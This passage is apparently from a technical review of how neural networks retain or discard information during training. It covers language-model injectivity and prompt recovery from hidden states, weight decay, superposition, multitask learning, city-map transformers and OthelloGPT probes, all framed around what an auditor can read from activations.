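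In *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020) put this into practice by training a small neural network as the decoder and measuring its loss on fresh examples. Apart from sampling error, their estimate can't exceed the true mutual information, and it remains practical for networks with hundreds of activations in a layer, where binning fails.

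The price of this repair is that "discarded" now means "discarded as far as these decoders are concerned".

A model may also use less information in its answer than a probe can find in its internal state, as with the German texts. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) measures this by dividing the information the answer carries about the truth by the information the internal state carries about it. If the state determines the digit but the answer reveals only whether the digit is odd, the ratio is 1 bit to 3.32 bits, or 0.30.

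### Networks that lose nothing in principle

Some networks can't discard anything until their last step, because their layers are reversible. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon built one in *i-RevNet* (2018). Reversible layers of this general kind split the activations into two halves, a and b, and output b and a + F(b), where F can be any computation. Since b is part of the output, F(b) can be computed again and subtracted to recover a. The i-RevNet classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand categories, about as accurately as a comparable ordinary network. A network can therefore perform well on a hard task without discarding information before its last step.

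Language models are not built to be reversible, but each layer adds its result to a running total instead of replacing it. Fedzechkina and colleagues note that these residual connections tend to prevent compression.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved something stronger. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Their theorem covers models of the usual design, which read text from left to right, with a finite vocabulary, a maximum length of prompt and sufficiently smooth activation functions. The weights start at random and then go through any finite number of ordinary training steps. With probability 1, any two different prompts then produce different internal states at the last position. The proof has four steps:

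1. Take two prompts and consider the squared distance between their final states as a function of the weights. This function is so smooth that it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, in the way that a curve on a sheet of paper has no area.
2. It isn't zero everywhere, because one can choose weights by hand that carry the first difference between the prompts through to the last position.
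3. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of making the two states equal.
4. A training step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but it can't flatten a region with volume into one without, except at points that themselves have no volume. Training therefore has zero probability of making the states equal later.

There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the result holds for all of them at once.

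The researchers also searched for exceptions by comparing the final states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in several models. They found no two the same. The closest pair in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart, far above the 0.000001 threshold below which they would have counted a collision.

The theorem doesn't account for the rounding that real computers do. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, notes that low-precision training also falls outside such proofs. He found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a few at 4 bits. The hardest prompts to separate also became harder to separate as they got longer.

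The claim that models discard unneeded information, taken literally, is therefore false for language models of this kind, at least for the text of the prompt. But the theorem does not depend on what a model has learned. It holds for an untrained network with random weights, and it would hold after training on any set of questions. It also covers only differences that appear in the prompt. If a test and a real conversation give a model identical text, its states will be identical too.

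The theorem also affects how to read reports of compression in language models. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters first gained information about its outputs and then lost information about its inputs, as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had predicted, while a smaller model failed to compress well. If the theorem applies to the larger model, the exact information in its final states about the full prompt can't have fallen, so the loss must have been in a coarser measure. That measure may still be more useful for predicting what a simple readout can find.

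### What recovering the prompt does for an auditor

Nikolaou and colleagues also turned their theorem into a procedure for recovering a prompt from a model's internal states. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so the procedure tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that state. It then fixes that token and does the same for the second position, and so on. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so recovering a 20-token prompt takes at most about a million trials. A search guided by gradients recovered every token of 100 such prompts, averaging 28 seconds per prompt.

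The method for recovering the prompt needs the model's weights and the states at every position. The last state alone determines the prompt in principle, but there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts to search. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

Even with every state available, how much of the input is recovered depends on how the search is run. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on 10-token prompts to GPT-2. It recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly at one setting and 97.5% at another that needed more computation, taking 27.5 seconds per token. Most failures were on common function words.

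These results matter more for privacy than for auditing. Anyone who stores a model's internal states is in effect storing the user's text, but an auditor usually has the prompt already. The activations are a fixed function of the prompt and the weights, so they can't contain anything about the outside world that the prompt and weights together lack. An auditor wants to learn what the model has worked out from the prompt. For example, a prompt may contain every clue that a conversation is a test, and an injective model will preserve all of those clues whether or not it has inferred that the conversation is a test.

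Nikolaou and colleagues write that missing information is not the reason a probe fails. They are right about the exact information in the prompt, but a failed probe can still show that the model has not put that information into a form a simple readout could use.

### Noise and weight decay

Even without a term for compression in the loss, several features of training can make unneeded information hard to use.

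Noise is one of them. If a signal with standard deviation a passes through random noise with standard deviation σ, and both follow a bell curve, the information that gets through is

½·log₂(1 + a²/σ²).

That comes to 3.3 bits if the signal is ten times as large as the noise, 0.5 bits if they are equal, and 0.007 bits if the signal is a tenth as large. A network trained with noise in its activations has to keep needed signals large, but the others can shrink below the noise. Rounding has a similar effect in a finished model.

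Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, added noise to internal states. One method of reconstructing prompts recovered 94% of those given to GPT-2 from clean states, but none after Bell added one kind of noise. That noise also damaged the model's predictions. Of the 1,536 noise settings Bell tested against an attacker who knew the setting, none kept both the predictions moderately good and the prompts moderately private. If everything that identifies a prompt sat in faint differences that the predictions never used, a little noise should have hidden it without much damage to the predictions.

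The evidence is mixed on whether a different kind of noise, the randomness of the training procedure, helps networks discard information. Saxe and colleagues found that tanh networks compressed without it. Kleinman and colleagues, who measured usable information instead, concluded that large training steps and small random batches play an important role in removing information a task doesn't need.

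A more definite cause is weight decay, a penalty on large weights that developers often add to the loss. Suppose a colour signal with variance 1 passes through two weights, u on the way into the representation and v on the way out to the answer. If colour makes up a share p of the questions, its squared error adds p(1 − uv)² to the loss, and weight decay adds λ(u² + v²). Write w for the product uv. For any given w, the penalty is smallest when u and v are equal, and it is then 2λw. The network therefore minimises

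p(1 − w)² + 2λw,

and the best w is 1 − λ/p if p is greater than λ, and zero otherwise.

With λ = 0.05, the network drops colour if fewer than 5% of questions are about it. The bottleneck gave the same threshold with β = 20, so in this small example weight decay has the same effect as the missing term, with λ in place of 1/β. Just above the threshold, the network keeps colour only faintly. At 10% of questions, w is 0.5. Below the threshold, training shrinks u and v towards zero but they never quite reach it, so the representation can remain injective while the colour becomes unreadable in practice. Chelombiev and colleagues observed the same tendency in real networks, where this kind of penalty significantly increased compression.

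### Limited capacity and superposition

A network may also lack room. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, studied this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Their model receives a list of features x, squeezes it into a shorter list of numbers h = Wx, and then tries to reconstruct the features as

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The loss is the sum of the features' squared errors, each weighted by that feature's importance. One can think of importance as the share of questions that depend on the feature. The researchers also varied sparsity, how often a feature is absent (zero) in an input.

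In one experiment, a model had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the model gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

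The smallest case, with two features and one number, shows why sparsity matters. Each feature is present with probability s, independently of the other, and when present takes a random value between 0 and 1. Feature 1 has importance 1, and feature 2 has a lower importance r.

The model could store only feature 1 and always guess the average for feature 2. This costs r times the variance of feature 2, which is r(s/3 − s²/4). Or it could store both in opposite directions, as h = x₁ − x₂, and read a positive h as feature 1 and a negative h as feature 2. This works perfectly unless both are present. If they are, each estimate is too low by the smaller of the two values, and the average cost comes to s²(1 + r)/6. Storing both is therefore better than dropping feature 2 whenever

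s < 4r/(2 + 5r).

For a second feature that is a tenth as important as the first (r = 0.1), the threshold is 16%:

| Share of inputs in which each feature is present | Loss if the model drops feature 2 | Loss if it stores both |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0104 | 0.0458 |
| 16% | 0.0047 | 0.0047 |
| 5% | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |
| 1% | 0.00033 | 0.00002 |

A model is therefore more likely to drop a feature if few questions depend on it, which makes r low, but more likely to keep it if it seldom appears in the input, because it then seldom interferes with other features. Most things a text could mention are absent from any particular text, so a language model may be able to represent far more features than it has dimensions.

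Stored features can still be lost when they are active at the same time. If two features have values of 0.7 and 0.4, h is 0.3, the same as if the values were 0.3 and 0, so the two cases can't be distinguished from h.

If no question depends on feature 2, then r and the threshold are both zero. Storing the feature would only interfere with feature 1, so the model performs better without it, no matter how rarely it occurs. Limited capacity can therefore make it beneficial for a network to discard unneeded information. If the network has a spare dimension, it can store the feature there without interference, so discarding it has no benefit.

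### Features that help only after the questions change

Unlike the toy model, which is given its features, a real network has to compute them from pixels or words, and training may never lead it to do so. *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions* (Zhang and Bottou, 2023) argues that representations mainly serve to put information into a form that a simple readout can use, rather than to filter it. The paper therefore compares representations by the lowest error a linear readout can achieve. If adding one representation to another lowers that error, the first counts as containing information that the second lacks.

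Suppose that either the beak or the wing markings are enough to identify every species in a set of bird photographs. One network might learn to compute beak shape and another wing markings. Both do as well as possible on the training photographs. Zhang and Bottou prove that when two representations each reach the lowest possible error on the training distribution, combining them does not improve performance on that distribution. But the proof does not cover other distributions, and the two networks may perform very differently if someone later asks about beaks. Once a network has learned the wing markings, also computing beak shape would not reduce its training error, so training does not favor learning it.

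They tested this by training the same network, a ResNet-50, on ImageNet several times with different random seeds. They then joined the final representations and trained a linear readout on a new task, identifying species in photographs from the iNaturalist collection:

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 75.58% | 37.91% |
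| One much wider ResNet-50 | 375 million | 78.46% | 38.71% |
| Four joined and trained as one network | 94 million | 75.62% | 41.89% |
| Four trained separately, then joined | 94 million | 78.15% | 46.55% |
| Ten trained separately, then joined | 235 million | 78.36% | 49.65% |

The wide network and the ten joined networks were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but the joined networks were 11 points better on the new task despite having fewer parameters. The wide network had plenty of room, so lack of room can't explain the gap. The separate training runs found the extra features, but a single run didn't find them all.

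Weight decay reduced accuracy on new tasks. Zhang and Bottou trained a smaller network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and then fitted a linear readout for the hundred categories of CIFAR-100. Weight decay raised accuracy on the original task from 91.4% to 94.9% but lowered it on the new one from 49.7% to 29.2%. When they trained on CIFAR-100 and fitted the readout for CIFAR-10, weight decay lowered accuracy on the new task by only 3 points, from 78.9% to 75.9%. A plausible reason is that telling a hundred categories apart requires most of the features needed to tell ten apart.

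A single ResNet-50 still identified 38% of the iNaturalist photographs correctly, among thousands of species, so it had kept a good deal of information that it didn't need for ImageNet. But the separately trained networks differed only in their random seeds, and each had useful features that the others lacked. Chance therefore partly determines which unneeded features a network has, and an auditor can't identify them from the list of trained questions alone.

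## Small networks trained on chosen sets of questions

Photographs have too many properties to list, so Zhang and Bottou could not say exactly what each of their networks had kept or lost. Researchers who build the inputs themselves can, because they know the value of every property and choose which properties the training questions depend on.

### Information that no question needs

Hermann and Lampinen found that image networks keep irrelevant properties in a weakened form. They also trained networks on images in which two properties predicted the label equally well. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, a probe could read colour almost perfectly from the trained network, but shape much less well. In some layers, shape was harder to read than it had been before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, texture was harder to read than shape. In each case,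 the property that was easier to read after training had also been easier to read from an untrained network.

In another experiment, the easier feature was less reliable. Each input was a string of 32 ones and zeros. Half of the string carried an easy feature, which a single weighted sum can extract. The other half carried a hard feature, which requires an exclusive-or. An exclusive-or is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and no weighted sum can compute it. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. Even when the easy feature matched it only 80% of the time, the networks relied mainly on that feature. They had only 256 training examples, so more data might have changed this. But the result shows that a network can fail to extract information that would have helped it answer the question it was trained on. The necessity claim applies only to networks that answer their question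 well.

Difficulty also affected which irrelevant information the networks kept. A probe could read the easy feature fairly accurately even when that feature had no relation to the label. It could also read single digits from the half of the input string that the network didn't need, with about 80% accuracy. But it could read the hard feature reliably only from networks that were using it, and more powerful decoders did little better. The networks had kept some of the unneeded input without computing anything complicated from it. Many of the questions auditors ask, such as whether a conversation is a test, are more like the hard feature.

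Some information is needed to work out an answer but not to state it. Kleinman and colleagues studied this with a task from neuroscience. A checkerboard of red and green squares is shown with a red target on one side and a green one on the other. The network must output the direction, left or right, of the target that matches the board's main colour. The targets swap sides at random, so the colour can't be inferred from the direction. After training, the last layer of a small network held 1 bit of usable information about the direction and almost none about the colour. Earlier layers still held information about the colour, because the network needed it to work out the direction. A version with ten colours gave a similar result.

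The questions a network was trained on earlier also affected what it kept. When the researchers trained networks to report colour for 20 passes through the data and then switched to direction, colour information in the last layer fell but did not disappear. More of it remained after longer training on colour. Knowing the questions in the final stage of training is therefore not enough to predict what a network holds.

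The same researchers then split the ten categories of CIFAR-10 into two arbitrary groups and trained a network to name only the group. As with the odd or even digit, the group provides 1 of the 3.32 bits needed to name the category. Early in training, the last layer gained more information about the category than the group provides, but it later lost information until the usable amount was no more than the group provides. The early rise probably happened because the groups were arbitrary, which made recognising the category a natural step towards naming the group.

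The later fall occurred only when each weight update used 128 examples or fewer and the training steps were fairly large. With an initial learning rate of 0.01, the network kept the extra information and still reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with 96.8% for a network that used a rate of 0.05 and discarded it. Training on CIFAR-100, where the groups consisted of related categories, produced no visible rise and fall, although the final representation was close to minimal.

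Decoders could still recover irrelevant properties with above-chance accuracy from Hermann and Lampinen's networks, while some of Kleinman and colleagues' networks lost them almost entirely. The studies used different tasks, training procedures and decoders, so it is hard to say which difference was responsible. In both studies, later layers tended to hold less irrelevant information.

### Rich and lazy learning

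The size of a network's initial weights also affects what it keeps. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield, 2022) describes two regimes. Large initial weights lead to lazy learning, in which training mostly adjusts the readout and barely changes the hidden layers. Small initial weights lead to rich learning, in which training reshapes the hidden layers to suit the task.

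A small network shows why. It has two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each with variance 1, and the right answer is always x₁. The hidden layer holds u₁x₁ and u₂x₂, and the output is v₁u₁x₁ + v₂u₂x₂. The input weights u₁ and u₂ start at s, and the readout weights v₁ and v₂ start at zero.

Since v₂ is zero, x₂ has no effect on the output. Changing u₂ would make no difference, and changing v₂ would only add error, so training leaves both alone. Meanwhile it has to bring the product u₁v₁ to 1. Gradient descent with small steps keeps u₁² − v₁² at its starting value, s², so u₁ ends at

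u₁ = √( (s² + √(s⁴ + 4)) / 2 ).

| Starting size s | Final size of x₁ in the hidden layer | Final size of x₂ in the hidden layer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.27 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 3.02 | 3 | 1.0 |

All three networks give perfect answers. When the weights start small, training has to enlarge x₁ a great deal, so the irrelevant input, x₂, ends up faint by comparison. When they start large, x₁ is already big enough for a small readout weight to produce the right answer, so x₂ stays as prominent as x₁. A linear probe could still recover x₂ from clean activations in every case, but it would take much less noise to hide x₂ in the network with small starting weights.

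The relative size of the weights in different layers matters too. If the input weights start at zero and the readout weights at 3, x₂ never enters the hidden layer, despite the large readout weights. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) and *Get rich quick* (2024) both report that changing this balance can move a network between the lazy and rich regimes even when the weights are small overall. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) argues that two regimes are too few to describe how representations change.

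Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022), in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, compared lazy and rich learning on a task with two contexts. People saw pictures of trees that varied in leafiness and branchiness, and judged whether to plant each tree in one of two gardens. The right answer depended on leafiness in one garden and branchiness in the other. The networks learned a simplified version with blobs instead of trees, whose horizontal and vertical positions each varied in five steps. After lazy learning, the hidden layer preserved the whole five-by-five grid in both contexts. After rich learning, it compressed whichever dimension was irrelevant in the current context. Brain scans of the participants showed a pattern like rich learning in parts of the parietal and prefrontal cortex, and a grid in early visual areas.

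The network needed both dimensions across its training. It could compress one of them only because it received the context together with the blob, and the context identified which dimension it needed.

### Questions that arrive after the bottleneck

A network that must form its representation before it receives the question doesn't have that option. *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2020) describes one called SciNet. Its encoder turns observations of a physical system into a few numbers, held in "latent neurons". Its decoder then receives those numbers and a question, and must answer without seeing the observations again. This arrangement is close to the one in Wentworth's theorem.

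In one experiment, the network SciNet received 50 positions of a swinging pendulum from its first five seconds and had to predict its position at a given time in the first ten seconds. Only the strength of the restoring force and the damping varied between pendulums. SciNet had three latent neurons. It stored the damping in one and the force in another, and kept the third nearly constant. Its typical error was below 2% of the size of the swing. Mass also affects a pendulum's motion, but every pendulum had the same mass, so the predictions did not require storing it.

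A collision experiment shows more clearly how a set of questions can merge different situations. One ball, fixed to a rod, circles a point until a free ball hits it. SciNet saw both balls before the collision. The question supplied the free ball's path afterwards and asked where the circling ball would be. With masses and rod length all equal to 1, the total angular momentum before the collision is

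J = ω − v,

where ω is the circling ball's rotation speed and v is one component of the free ball's velocity. The collision doesn't change J. The decoder can therefore add the free ball's later velocity to J to get the new rotation speed, and it needs nothing else from the earlier observations. The latent neuron duly stored J, and the typical error was below 4% of the rod's length.

J is 2 when ω is 3 and v is 1, and also when ω is 5 and v is 3. Both cases give the same internal state, so no decoder could recover the free ball's original speed from it. However, the researchers gave SciNet only one latent neuron for this experiment, so it had no room for anything else once the questions required J.

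Iten and colleagues also prove that a network with a smooth decoder needs at least n latent neurons if the answers to some of the questions together determine n quantities that can vary independently. A smooth function of fewer than n numbers can't fill an n-dimensional space, just as a smooth curve can't cover a sheet of paper. The proof requires smoothness because without it a network could pack several quantities into one number, like the digit and colour stored in a single activation.

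They used qubits, the basic units of quantum information, to test how many latent neurons SciNet needed. SciNet received the results of some measurements and had to predict the results of others. Its errors fell until it had two latent neurons for one qubit and six for a pair, the same numbers of variables that physicists use to describe those states. When the measurements it received were too limited to determine the state, its errors stayed high however many neurons it had.

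Poulsen Nautrup, Metger and colleagues (2020), in *Operationally meaningful representations of physical systems in neural networks*, divided the questions among several decoders. The physical system was a pair of particles with masses m₁ and m₂ and electric charges q₁ and q₂. An encoder received data on how each particle moved after a collision and how it moved near a reference charge, which was enough to work out all four quantities.

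Two decoders each had to find the angle at which to strike one of the particles so that it would fly into a hole under gravity. That angle depends on the particle's mass. Two more had to roll a particle into a hole while the other particle's charge pulled or pushed on it. The strength of that force depends on the product of the charges, q₁ × q₂, and none of the questions depended on either charge by itself.

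The network stored m₁ in one latent neuron, m₂ in another, and roughly q₁ × q₂ in the third. Charges of 0.2 and 0.6 have the same product as charges of 0.3 and 0.4, so the network gave both pairs almost the same internal state. No one could later recover the first particle's charge from the representation, although the encoder's input contained it.

Two features of the design encouraged the network to discard the separate charges. It had only three latent neurons, too few for four independent quantities. The training loss also penalized communication. Each decoder received the latent numbers through adjustable noise, and more noise lowered the penalty, so transmitting a number reduced the total loss only if the decoder needed it.

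The researchers then replaced the encoder with two, each of which received data about only one particle. The questions stayed the same, but the network now stored each charge separately, because neither encoder had the information to compute the product of the charges. What a network stores therefore depends on what information each of its parts receives, as well as on what the questions require.

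### Enough tasks to determine every variable

Adding questions can force a network to keep more information. Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-task Learning*, tested this on three collections of artificial images, in which a few known factors determined each image. They generated ten tasks for each collection. In each task, a randomly weighted network turned the factors into a number that the trained network had to predict. They compared networks trained on all ten tasks with networks trained on one.

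A separate decoder could rebuild pictures that closely resembled the originals from the ten-task representations, but it produced very poor pictures from the single-task ones. One number can be enough to answer one of these tasks, but ten different functions of a few factors can together determine those factors. The ten-task representations were also more disentangled, meaning that different factors occupied more clearly separate parts of them. The evidence that disentanglement itself improved performance was inconclusive.

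Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, prove how many tasks are enough in one setting. A hidden point has D coordinates, and a network receives a series of noisy observations of it that an unknown function has scrambled. Each task is a yes-or-no question about which side of a boundary the point lies on. For D = 2, the boundaries are straight lines across a square.

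A yes-or-no answer reveals little about where the point is, but the probability of "yes" reveals much more. A point close to the line could easily be on either side, given the noise, while a point far from it could not. If t observations each have noise of size σ, and d is the distance from the line to the point's estimated position, then the probability that the point lies above the line is

P = Φ(d√t / σ),

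where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. A network that outputs the right probability has therefore implicitly measured the distance.

Suppose σ/√t is 0.1. If the network gives an 84% probability that x₁ is above zero, its estimate of x₁ is 0.1. If it gives a 98% probability that x₁ + x₂ is above zero, the estimated point is 0.2 from the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, which makes x₁ + x₂ about 0.28 and x₂ about 0.18. Two boundaries at different angles are enough to locate a point in a plane, and D suitably different boundaries are enough in D dimensions. Vafidis and colleagues prove that any network that gives optimal probabilities for such a set of tasks must encode the best estimate of every coordinate. With the usual output functions, a linear probe can approximately recover that estimate.

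The tasks have to cover every direction, as in the theory of multi-task learning. In experiments with randomly chosen boundaries, probes performed badly with fewer tasks than dimensions, and much better once there were at least as many. Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, were almost perfect from that point on. Recurrent networks, which update one internal state as observations arrive, often needed more tasks.

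For D = 2, the researchers also tested whether a probe would work in situations it had not been fitted to, by fitting it on three quarters of the square and testing it on the remaining quarter. Across five recurrent networks, it explained a median of 96% of the variance in the true coordinates, compared with 97% when its training examples came from the whole square. An auditor would want a probe to generalize in this way, since labelled examples seldom cover every situation of interest.

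Networks trained without noise did not form the same two-dimensional map. Without noise, a network can determine with certainty which side of each line the point is on, so it does not need to represent the distance. More noise in training made the coordinates easier to recover, even though it lowered accuracy on the training tasks. With enough noise, networks trained on three tasks matched networks trained on twelve with less noise.

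The theorem also assumes that every task applies to every input. Networks that handle one task at a time, according to context, don't meet this condition, and Vafidis and colleagues suggest that this is why they typically don't form disentangled representations. The networks in the garden experiment could compress a dimension for the same reason.

### Seven questions about one map

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) examines what happens when networks answer different questions about the same world. The world was a flat map of 5,075 real cities, each with more than 100,000 inhabitants and a random ID number unrelated to its location. Small six-layer transformers learned to complete statements such as "the distance between city 865 and city 4879 is 769", written in a compact code. They were not given any coordinates, just as language models trained on records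 of Othello games are not shown the board.

A city's number says nothing about where it is, so a network has to store locations in its weights and use them to produce suitable activations when the number appears. There were seven tasks. They differ in how much of the map they determine, because some changes to a map leave every answer to a task the same:

| Task | What the network has to give | Changes to the map that alter no answer |
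|---|---|---|
| Distance | The distance between two cities | Moving, turning or mirroring it |
| Perimeter | The perimeter of a shape with cities as corners | Moving, turning or mirroring it |
| Angle | The angle formed by three cities | The same, and resizing it |
| Triangle area | The area between three cities | The same as for distance, and stretching it one way while squeezing it another |
| Compass | The direction from one city to another, out of eight | Moving or resizing it |
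| Inside | Whether a city lies within the area enclosed by others | Moving, turning, mirroring or resizing it, or stretching it in any direction |
| Crossing | Whether two lines between cities cross | The same as for inside |

Park trained a separate network on each task and fitted linear probes to read each city's coordinates from the network's activations. The probes eventually worked very well for every task except crossing. None of the tasks required the network to output coordinates, so this is a clear case where information needed for the trained questions could also be used to answer a new one.

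Part of the success came from the probes, though. A network trained only on distances has no information about which way is north, since the distances would be the same on an upside-down map. The probe learns the orientation from the coordinates of the cities it is fitted on, and a linear probe can turn, mirror and stretch the network's map to match them. A probe that reads latitude accurately therefore shows that the network represents the layout of the cities, but not that it represents which way is north.

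The coordinates were decodable from most networks, but the activations had very different shapes. When Park plotted the directions in which the activations varied most, the cities formed threads in the distance network, a sheet in the angle network and separate clusters in the compass network. Networks trained on the same task from different random starts also differed considerably. These shapes formed in about the first 15% of training, then barely changed while accuracy continued to improve.

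Park compared the networks using centred kernel alignment (CKA). This method subtracts each network's average activations, then makes a table of how similar the activations are for every pair of cities. CKA measures how closely two networks' tables match, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match. Rotating or resizing a representation doesn't change the score.

For networks trained on single tasks, some CKA values were as low as 0.48. Park then trained networks on two or three tasks at once and compared pairs that had no task in common, such as one trained on distance and triangle area and another trained on angle and compass. Their average alignment rose to about 0.85 in the last three layers. Two tasks were enough to reach that level, and a third made little difference except in an earlier layer. Networks trained on the same tasks from different random starts also became more alike.

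This result supports the multitask scaling hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 as one reason why large networks trained in different ways develop similar representations. According to the hypothesis, fewer representations work as the number of tasks grows, so networks that learn more tasks have fewer ways to differ. In the map tasks, for example, an upside-down map works for distance but not for distance and compass direction together.

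But a shortage of suitable maps can't fully explain the change. Linear probes could already find the coordinates in most single-task networks, so training on more tasks mainly changed how the networks arranged information they already contained. Park considers the reason an open question. Every network was trained on 42 million examples, which suggests that the variety of tasks mattered more than the amount of training. However, each task had its own million distinct examples, so a network trained on two tasks also received twice as many distinct examples as a network trained on one.

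An alignment of 0.85 also leaves room for substantial differences. Suppose two networks both represent longitude and latitude, each with variance 1, and each network also represents one independent property that the other lacks, with variance w. Their CKA is

2 / (2 + w²),

which is 0.85 when w is about 0.6. Each network could therefore hold a fairly prominent property that is missing from the other. Hermann and Lampinen found a related problem in their experiments with easy and hard features. A network trained to report both had a representation very similar to that of a network trained only on the easy one, so a similarity score could hide the fact that it had learned the hard one as well.

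All of Park's tasks depend on the same two coordinates, so the experiment shows that different questions can lead to similar representations when they need the same information, but it doesn't test questions that need different information. Park used small networks with one architecture. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) applies probes and CKA to permutations, another small world in which researchers know exactly how the properties relate.

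Unlike networks trained on the other tasks, a network trained only on crossing never did much better than chance, and probes could not find the coordinates in it. When Park trained a network on crossing together with any other task, it learned both. Park suggests that the other task leads the network to form coordinates, which the network can then use for crossing. If this is right, adding a question can require extra information, and it can also give the network information that it needed for another question but could not learn from that question alone.

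One network learned all seven tasks. Without any probe, plotting its activations along the directions in which they varied most produced a recognisable map of the world.

### Adding cities after training

Park then tested whether the seven-task network would apply new knowledge from one task to the others. Park invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and fine-tuned the network (trained it further) on data that included them in only one task. The data contained 100,000 examples of that task with Atlantis cities, a sample of the original training data to prevent forgetting, and a few examples of every task without Atlantis cities.

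The network became much better at answering all the other kinds of question about the new cities when it learned about Atlantis through angles, but when it learned through distances, it improved only on questions about distance.

Missing information can't explain this difference, because distances to three known cities that don't lie in a line fix a city's position on a flat map, and the network had far more than three for each new city. It also had a representation of the old cities that served all seven tasks. Yet fine-tuning on distance made the network store the new locations in a form that its computations for the other tasks could not use.

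Combining tasks didn't solve the problem. Park fine-tuned the network on each of the 21 pairs of tasks, expecting each pair to do about as well on every question as the better of its two tasks had done alone. Pairs that included distance often did worse, because the distance examples undid some of the benefit of the other task.

Park found the same pattern with a linear probe, which was fitted on 4,000 of the original cities and then used to locate Atlantis. The probe's errors were nearly ten times as large when the network had been fine-tuned on pairs of tasks that included distance as when it had been fine-tuned on other pairs. An auditor using such a probe might have concluded that the network had no information about where Atlantis was, even though it was giving correct distances to the new cities.

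The network trained only on distance had also been the least like the other single-task networks. In general, the more similar two single-task networks were, the better new cities carried over from one task to the other in the seven-task network, although the relationship was loose. Park hypothesizes that fine-tuning on a task like distance changes parts of the activations that the shared map doesn't use. The evidence is correlational, and the mechanism is unknown. A network with about four times as many parameters had the same difficulty, so limited capacity is an unlikely cause.

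When Park included Atlantis from the start of training on all seven tasks, the probe located its cities as accurately as any others, so the location itself was not unusual.

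## What next-token prediction leaves inside a model

Park's networks had to answer up to seven kinds of question about one map. A language model's main training asks only one kind, which is what token comes next. That question covers a great deal, because the answer depends on geography in one text and on arithmetic in another. It also reaches beyond the next token. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

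P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

A model that predicts the next token perfectly in every context therefore also gives the right probability for every possible continuation.

A recurrent network's internal state must contain whatever the network will need later. A transformer can look back at earlier positions, so in principle it could compute only what it needs to predict the next token at each position, and work out everything else when it comes up. If it did, an auditor would find little in its activations beyond what it uses to predict the next token.

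### Boards that share the same legal moves

The board game Othello has become the standard test case. Two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. In 2022 Li and colleagues trained OthelloGPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only a list of the squares played, without colours, a board or the rules. Because the moves were random, the best possible prediction splits the probability equally among the legal moves.

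Different boards can have the same legal moves. Suppose it is Black's turn, and a row ends with an empty square, a black disc and then one more disc at the edge. Whatever the colour of the edge disc, Black can't capture anything along this row by playing in the empty square, because the neighbouring disc is already black. On the next turn, White can capture the black disc by playing there, but only if the edge disc is white. If no other line is involved, the colour of the edge disc is therefore needed to predict White's move, even though it didn't help predict Black's.

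Li and colleagues nevertheless found that probes could recover the board from OthelloGPT's activations. According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), nonlinear probes were correct about 88–98% of the time, but linear probes only 76–79%. The nonlinear probes might therefore have been computing the board themselves, a possibility that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises. But when Li and colleagues changed the activations to match an edited board, the model predicted moves that were legal on that board. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues largely resolved the doubt about the probes by showing that linear probes work well if they label each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. These labels fit the training question, which is always about the player to move.

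These findings became well-known evidence that next-token prediction can produce a world model, or internal structure that tracks the state of the environment. Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. *How High Is 0.6?* points out that one can guess part of the board from the list of moves without working out any captures. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports that board probes and next-move predictions relied on nearly independent parts of the activations, so a decodable board may only weakly influence the moves the model predicts.

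The choice of training games also matters. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier work by Vafa and colleagues on a version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games. That version might predict a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. The version trained on random games did not have these problems. Random play reaches a much wider variety of positions, which probably makes it harder for a model to do well by learning common sequences.

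### How a model extends a new question

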